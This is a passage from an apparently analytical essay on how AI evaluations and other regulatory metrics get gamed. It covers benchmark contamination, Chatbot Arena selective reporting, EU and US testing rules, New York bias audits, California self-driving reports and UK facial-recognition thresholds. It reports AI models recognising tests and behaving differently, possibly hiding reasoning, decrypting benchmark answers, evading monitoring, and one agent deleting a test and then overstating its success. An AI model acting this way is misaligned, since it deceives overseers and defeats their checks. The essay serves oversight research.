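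A rule on retesting should therefore make companies report every attempt, not just the best. In this example, the 20 samples would contain about 17,600 acceptable answers out of 20,000, a combined score close to 88%, so the model would clearly fail. To stop companies from hiding failed attempts, the regulator could require them to register each test before running it, or draw the samples itself.

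Banning retests completely would be too harsh, because a model with a true rate of 91% should pass but would fail a single test of 1,000 questions about 12% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would fail about 6% of the time, and the 88% model's chance of passing would fall to about 0.3%. A larger sample helps both the regulator and an honest company, though it costs more when people have to grade the answers.

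A company that has improved its model should get a new test, because the old results describe a different model. The rule would have to specify how large a change qualifies. Otherwise a company could make a trivial change after each failure and be tested again as if it had never failed.

### Europe's duty without a pass mark

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols. They must also carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave, and document the results. These requirements have applied since August 2025. But *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) says the EU has not specified which methods would satisfy them.

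On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. According to Mills, it can also appoint independent experts and require access to a model's source code and weights. The maximum fines are the same as those for breaching the high-risk requirements.

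Selective reporting is much riskier when a regulator can repeat the test. If a developer reported 90% for the model in the example, and the AI Office tested the model on its own 1,000 questions from the same pool, the new score would usually fall within two percentage points of 88%. A single result like this would justify asking for the records, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden failed attempts.

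Without a pass mark, a poor test result doesn't show whether the developer has broken the law. The AI Office would still have to show that the developer had assessed or reduced the risk inadequately, and the developer could defend its choices. Martino Lena argues that many of these choices are judgements about which errors matter most, even though they look technical.

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is a cautious choice for a capability test, and OpenAI disclosed it. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. Its capability score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they are left out and 30% if they count as failures. A law that requires an evaluation but doesn't specify the scoring would allow all three.

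OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It still released the model, relying mainly on its underlying alignment for safety, but said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A pass mark for monitoring might have prevented the release, but regulators would first have needed a reliable way to measure how much monitoring is enough.

Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety levels while the technology changes so fast. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgements developers have to make when testing a model. Developers would record each decision and their reasons under the same headings. They could still choose how to score refusals, for example, but the AI Office could see who had made an unusual choice. The list wouldn't determine whether a model was safe enough, but regulators would need less knowledge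 to write it than to set a pass mark, and it would make results easier to compare.

### Washington's classified threshold

The United States has a formally voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, required officials to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

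Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission to release a model. On paper, then, a high score brings a model within the framework but can't prevent its release.

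*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval by the end of the month. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. A developer may therefore need approval in practice without knowing what its model has to do to get it.

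Officials completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. That month, the White House and some leading companies published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

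The government's civilian testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If political staff can influence the testers, a developer may suspect that what happens to its model depends on something other than the test results, and outsiders can't easily check without published research.

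The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the executive order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and leaves the government's established model evaluators in a supporting role. It argues that the civilian centre should lead. The NSA presumably knows more about cyberattacks, but a civilian body could more easily explain its methods in public if it were independent and had resumed publishing.

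The government has good reason to keep the cyber tasks secret, since some might help attackers. But it could still publish the threshold and the consequences of crossing it.

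## How developers and models distort test results

Publishing a threshold helps only if the scores officials compare with it are reliable. Test questions can leak into a model's training data. Developers can tune a model to a test whose format they know, or test many versions of the model and report only the best score. A model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Leaked questions

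Data contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, as it did with GPT-4. This happens easily because models learn from vast amounts of internet text, including discussions of benchmarks and their answers. Gasser and colleagues mention a similar case with Meta's Llama 2.

Leaked test questions raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. If 50 of a test's 200 questions have leaked, a model that would normally score 60% gets all 50 right plus 60% of the other 150, which raises its score to 70%. A model that would normally score 90% rises only to 92.5%. The gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, although neither has become more capable. An evaluator can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the models do worse on them.

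Many test authors put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them before training. This doesn't work if somebody copies the questions into a blog post without the string.

A model can also come across leaked answers while taking the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a model's searches can find them. Anthropic also found cases where its model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers, which took some skill, but not the browsing skill that BrowseComp's name suggests. Cleaner training data wouldn't have prevented either problem.

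### Tuning a model to Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

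Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could gain an advantage on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They combined records of about two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 to look for models that companies were testing in private. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

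Part of the advantage came from having more data. A company that ran a model on its own servers could keep every prompt visitors sent, while a developer whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data about it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received less than a third.

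To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. The model had learned what Arena visitors tend to ask and which answers they like. This differs from contamination because the model hadn't seen the test questions.

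The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts on which another AI model picks the winner, so the result is not evidence of how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the leaderboard's. ArenaHard is therefore a reasonable stand-in, but the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is uncertain.

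### Choosing the best of many scores

Companies could also test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will probably be too high, because chance affects the votes. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then:

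expected best score = average score + c × σ

The multiplier c is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. A company's choice of the highest score from these versions is similar to retaking a safety test until it gets a pass.

Estimates of the gain vary widely, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives two that don't fit together. Its summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, but the detailed account of the simulation says about 50 points from 20. The formula shows what each estimate implies about the spread of scores:

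| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, detailed account | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| Arena's reply | 50 | about 11, after 3,000 votes | 5 |

Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena's own figure is roughly what chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes. The simulation also let the versions differ in quality, and Arena sees nothing wrong with a company finding and releasing its best one. That is fair if the version that wins the most votes is also better at other things, but if it only pleases Arena visitors more, its higher score will mislead a customer who wants something else.

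Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the higher score still gains four places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

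Arena made two stronger points in its reply. Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider, including Cohere, which had tested nine such models in 2025. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of early luck. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points and 9,000 unbiased votes follow, the overstatement falls to about three points.

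The reply didn't address the scores that companies never publish. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found these unpublished scores the most interesting point in the paper. He argued that if companies can quietly withdraw weak versions, the leaderboard encourages gaming and outsiders lose useful evidence about how well each company is doing.

### Llama 4 and what changed afterwards

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model that it had entered on the leaderboard was not the one the public could download. The leaderboard's operator said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version scored significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

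Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported the remarks in January 2026. If LeCun is right, customers could not have obtained a single model that matched all the published scores, even if each score was accurate.

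Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares Singh and colleagues' recommendations with the policy in force in October 2026, which Arena sets out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives the results of private tests only to the company, which can withdraw a model during testing |
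| Publish a limit on private versions | Companies may test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Two other changes are directly relevant to the Llama 4 episode. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that a company tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. Arena had planned to label scores only when a company tested more than ten versions at once, so the final rule is broader. Under a rule in place by the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a score listed before a model's official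 release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

These rules make it harder to enter one model and release another. But private testing continues, and because Arena doesn't publish those results, outsiders can't easily tell whether companies now test fewer versions than Meta did.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

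A score can be accurate and still mislead people about what it measures. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is named for. A test called "reasoning" has low construct validity if a model can do well on it by remembering facts.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well they showed that the benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. It found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and it offers a checklist for future benchmarks. These weaknesses also matter outside research, because a lawmaker who sees a benchmark called "safety" may reasonably assume that a high score means a safe model.

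Arena found a flaw in its own steerability score, which was supposed to show how well a model follows a user's wishes. Until September 2026, the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made 20 mistakes in 100 replies and fixed 18 of them would have scored 90%, while one that made two mistakes in 100 replies and fixed one would have scored 50%, although most people would prefer the second model. Arena now scores every reply it can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time.

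*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored as safer, and scores also rose with training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

These benchmarks may still be useful despite their correlation with capability, since a model that knows more medicine may well give fewer dangerous answers to patients. But if models of a certain capability typically score 80 on a safety benchmark, and a new model of that capability scores 83, only the three extra points are evidence of anything besides capability. A legal pass mark on such a benchmark would mostly keep weaker models off the market, which are probably not the ones that worry lawmakers most.

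More recent evidence suggests that some safety tests don't follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with the testing organisation Apollo Research, examined the OpenAI model o3 during the part of its training that aimed only to make it more capable. In many of the tests for misconduct, such as falsifying records, o3 misbehaved about as often as before or more often. At least for this model, these tests measured something other than capability. But during the same training, o3 became much more likely to say that it might be taking a test.

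### Models that recognise a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often they mention being in a test. In tests of its conduct, o3 did so in 2% of samples at the start of training and 20.6% by the end, although the training didn't include such tests. Such remarks are rare in real use. OpenAI looked for any reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader category, and confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

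The trend since then is less clear. According to *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by the consultancy SEIKOURI, OpenAI said in December 2026 that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often. But Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

A drop in how often a model's written reasoning mentions grading or oversight is hard to interpret. In one of the o3 tests, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capability training and the model's release, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become better behaved, or it may have stopped writing out some of its reasoning. OpenAI couldn't yet tell which.

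Anthropic's investigators also use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then rates how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the rating was high in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's safety report in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic gives little idea whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

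Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside researcher, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of its instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing made little difference, with its rate going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

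OpenAI found the opposite pattern in November 2026. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied what AI agents did when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. They compared the agents' success rates in tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

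They then changed what they told the models. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective sharply raised the success rate and naming a wrong one sharply lowered it. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% when told that the same test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Presumably a model looking for planted instructions is more likely to mistake a genuine warning for one.

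This may explain part of the disagreement over direction. A model can look safer than it is if it guesses correctly what a test rewards, and more dangerous if it guesses wrongly. In the OpenAI study, the models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour.

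Test recognition can distort two models' scores on the same test by different amounts and in different directions. A regulator therefore can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, and can't safely rank the models by their scores.

### What each remedy fixes

Developers and evaluators have several ways to make test results more trustworthy, but most of them leave at least one of these problems untouched.

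| Remedy | Leaked questions | Tuning to the test | Reporting only the best score | Recognising the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test questions | Prevents it while they stay private | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Independent evaluators | Helps if they write new questions | Helps | Prevents it if they publish every attempt | No effect by itself |
| Tests resembling real use | Helps if the material is recent | Makes it less harmful | No effect | Helps a lot |
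| Monitoring after release | Avoids it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Mostly avoids it |

When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the developer can read the private test questions because they pass through its servers, as visitors' prompts did on Chatbot Arena. To guard against this, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, get the developer to agree not to keep the questions, or use each set only once.

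Independent evaluation doesn't guarantee full reporting either. Chatbot Arena, which no AI developer ran, let companies keep their unsuccessful results private. As with retests, an evaluator prevents this selective reporting only if it has to report every attempt.

The most promising remedy for test recognition is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the beginning of each, and has the new model write what comes next. Models suspect a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The contents list of the GPT-5.6 safety report shows that OpenAI has applied the method to both ChatGPT conversations and the company's internal use.

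The simulation is less helpful for dangers that almost never come up in ordinary conversations. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The method also depends on real conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't see because they are private. OpenAI has been looking into public data as a substitute. Until outside evaluators have one, they will often lack the most realistic test, even though they are best placed to report every attempt.

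Tuning a model to a known test can also be useful if the test is realistic. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use, because the tests were close enough to the actual work.

Monitoring after release avoids most of these difficulties by measuring the behaviour itself. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so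 the rates may not hold for other users, but the study shows that an outsider can do this kind of monitoring when the data is available.

The drawback of monitoring is that it finds problems only after release. A company can repair faulty software once a monitor finds the fault, but it can't take back a model's help with a biological weapon. It still needs to test for dangers like that before release, even if the tests are less accurate.

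OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. The company has also begun to track the gap between its agents' behaviour in safety tests and in real use. A regulator could require every large developer to report that gap for each test it relies on. If a model behaved safely in 95% of test cases but only 80% of comparable real cases, the regulator would know not to rely much on a 95% score from the next model on the same test.

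## Metrics chosen because they are easy to collect or meet

A regulator that asks developers how much a system's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in real use still has to define real use, choose which failures to count and decide how large a gap matters. Selection for convenience happens when somebody picks a metric, defines it or sets its level, and gaming starts only after those choices are fixed.

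Most defences against gaming do little about a badly chosen metric. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated its figure correctly even if the figure leaves out what matters. It is more useful to ask who chose the metric, what else they could have chosen and what their choice left out. Convenience has shaped the metrics for hiring software, self-driving cars and police searches, as well as the use of training compute as a metric.

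The two problems can overlap. A company is gaming the metric if it is allowed to choose its own definition for each report and does so after seeing the results.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

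The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

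Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a tool's impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The impact ratio was an easy choice because it follows existing federal guidelines and uses categories that many employers already report to the federal government. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) notes that these have long been concerns in hiring. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied.

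### How the definitions change the result

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, after two rounds of comments from employers, software companies, advocacy groups and others. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

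Suppose two employers use the same tool and both give its score 40% of the weight. One splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample, so the score is the largest factor and the law applies. The other gives the interview the remaining 60%, so the law doesn't apply, even though the score has the same weight.

An earlier draft also covered tools that "modify" a human conclusion without overruling it, but the final rules dropped that word. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition. The department did, however, widen coverage by removing a technical condition from its definition of machine learning.

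The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on the combined audit only if it contributed its own data. The invented example below adds a second job to the one with a ratio of 0.75:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
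| First job | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Second job | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs combined | 90 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.89 |

The combined figure is above 0.8 although no decision about any applicant has changed. A woman applying for the first job would learn more from the separate figures.

Pooling can also make a tool look worse. Suppose 150 men and 50 women apply for one job, and the tool selects half of each group. For another job, 50 men and 150 women apply, and it selects a tenth of each group. Men and women are selected at the same rate within each job, but the combined rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.5. A pooled ratio therefore can't reliably show whether a particular employer's use of a tool is fair.

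The department also had to decide how to audit tools that score applicants. Its first draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, which was a poor measure because the ratio between averages depends on the scale. If women average 40 points and men 60, the ratio is 0.67, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.875 without changing anyone's rank. The final rules instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

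That solves the problem of scale but doesn't account for the score each employer requires to advance. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio is 1, indicating parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. Using each employer's actual cut-off would reveal this, but it would take more work and make pooling harder.

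Some omissions are easier to justify. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's illustration, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90, so the ratio is weak evidence about the tool. However, leaving out small groups gives the public the least information about some of the people most exposed to discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

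Employers also often don't know an applicant's race or sex. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% reported missing information of this kind. The researchers calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 70% of the ratios fell below 0.8. That share dropped to 28%, which is still substantial, under the probably more realistic assumption that these applicants resembled the others.

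When there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data, and the city sets no requirements for the quality of test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, so they tested the generator rather than the hiring tool.

### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. Eighteen had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

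These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or have chosen to withhold the results. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

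Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This may be because employers chose fairer tools, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then refused to post them. A low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, and a company might reasonably fear a lawsuit more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. The four-fifths rule can therefore influence what employers publish even though Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

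Gerchick and colleagues found a larger collection of 116 audits by November 2024, and the results were less favourable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. A single low ratio among a dozen or more puts an audit in that group, so this finding contradicts the earlier result less sharply than it might seem.

### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

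The number of complaints was a convenient but poor measure of whether employers were complying. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer used, and many who did complain by telephone might not have reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city nevertheless told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the bias audits the law requires, so it has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

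The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and get technical help with reviewing them. But it cited limited resources in declining to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale describes a department with more money and staff, and expects it to enforce its laws more aggressively in general under Commissioner Sam Levine. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it wouldn't change what the impact ratio measures.

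### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the cars stopped driving themselves. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*.

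The *California Code of Regulations* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required it. The second condition depends on judgement. If a test driver takes the wheel near a cyclist, someone has to decide whether safety required it or the driver was just being careful.

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers take control 20 times near other road users. One company reports all 20 disengagements. The other reviews the recordings, decides that 15 were unnecessary and reports five. The first company appears to have one disengagement every 500 miles and the second appears to have one every 2,000, although their cars may be equally safe.

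The comparison would be unreliable even with identical definitions. A car that drives on quiet, wide roads needs less help than one in a crowded city centre. A company with cautious drivers may also have more disengagements than one whose drivers wait until the last moment to take over. If the DMV had rewarded low numbers, it might have encouraged drivers to wait.

Changes of control were easy to count because test cars could record each one. Safety was much harder to measure, since serious crashes are rare and a small test fleet might drive for years without one. The count omitted how severe each event was and what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

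The California DMV decided to replace the reports after companies and others commented on its proposed rules. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The department agreed, and expected the replacement to give it a better view of events that mattered for safety.

California's new autonomous vehicle rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and were the most significant update in eight years, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists the new measures as system failures, immobilised vehicles, and hard braking. Inside Global Tech notes that the reporting duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs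 a driver.

These measures cover some problems that a disengagement count could miss, such as a driverless car blocking a junction with nobody inside to take control. Sensors can also record hard braking without anyone judging whether safety required it, though the regulator has to decide how hard the braking must be to count.

Companies still have to use judgement when reporting system failures, which are cases where a test driver took over because a failure affected the car's ability to drive. If every sensor is working but the software misjudges a cyclist, one company might call that a failure and another a poor decision by a working system. The change also narrowed what companies have to report, partly at the industry's request. It may still produce better information, but a fair comparison would need to count the dangerous takeovers that no longer appear in the reports.

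### The match threshold for police facial recognition

British police chose between two thresholds when they searched for suspects' faces. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, explains that officers compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of possible matches.

A threshold sets how similar a photo must be to appear on the list. If two photos score 0.72 and 0.63, a threshold of 0.6 returns both, while a threshold of 0.7 returns only the first. Raising the threshold removes some innocent people from the results, but it can also remove the person the police are looking for.

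In September 2024 police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report this from the council's own documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

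According to the documents, the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, which is 420 fewer per 1,000 searches. A potential match is only a suggestion, so these percentages don't show whether the higher threshold hurt investigations. It would have badly damaged them if 300 of those 420 searches had included the right person, but if only 20 had, it would mostly have spared officers from checking the wrong people.

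Police nationwide ran 252,798 retrospective facial recognition searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. If the same percentages applied to all of them, the lower threshold would produce potential matches in about 106,000 more searches a year.

To choose a threshold sensibly, the council needed to know how many correct matches each one lost and how many false ones it prevented, for each group of people. To find this out, the police would have had to trace the outcomes of their searches or test the software with photos of people whose identities they knew. Counting the searches that returned a suggestion was easier. It also made the lower threshold look better, because wrong suggestions counted as much as right ones.

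The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that trained officers review every result before acting further. This should catch many mistakes, and as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London police's facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

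The council chose the threshold on behalf of the forces that wanted more leads, and the people who might be falsely matched had no comparable say. An AI company that revises its own safety threshold when a model is ready for release has a similar conflict of interest. The council and the Home Office have refused to disclose the threshold now in use, which makes the choice harder to challenge.

Some police forces are more open about live facial recognition, a separate system that scans people in public places. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police uses the same threshold and requires "a full rationale" before anyone lowers it. We can't infer from these figures what threshold would suit the national database, because different software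 may score the same faces differently. But the council could adopt South Wales's procedure, with a higher threshold as the default and a lower one only when an officer gives written reasons.

Better software could reduce the conflict between finding suspects and avoiding bias. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. It expected to start using the algorithm in 2026, though someone will still have to choose the threshold.

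### When a convenient metric is worth having

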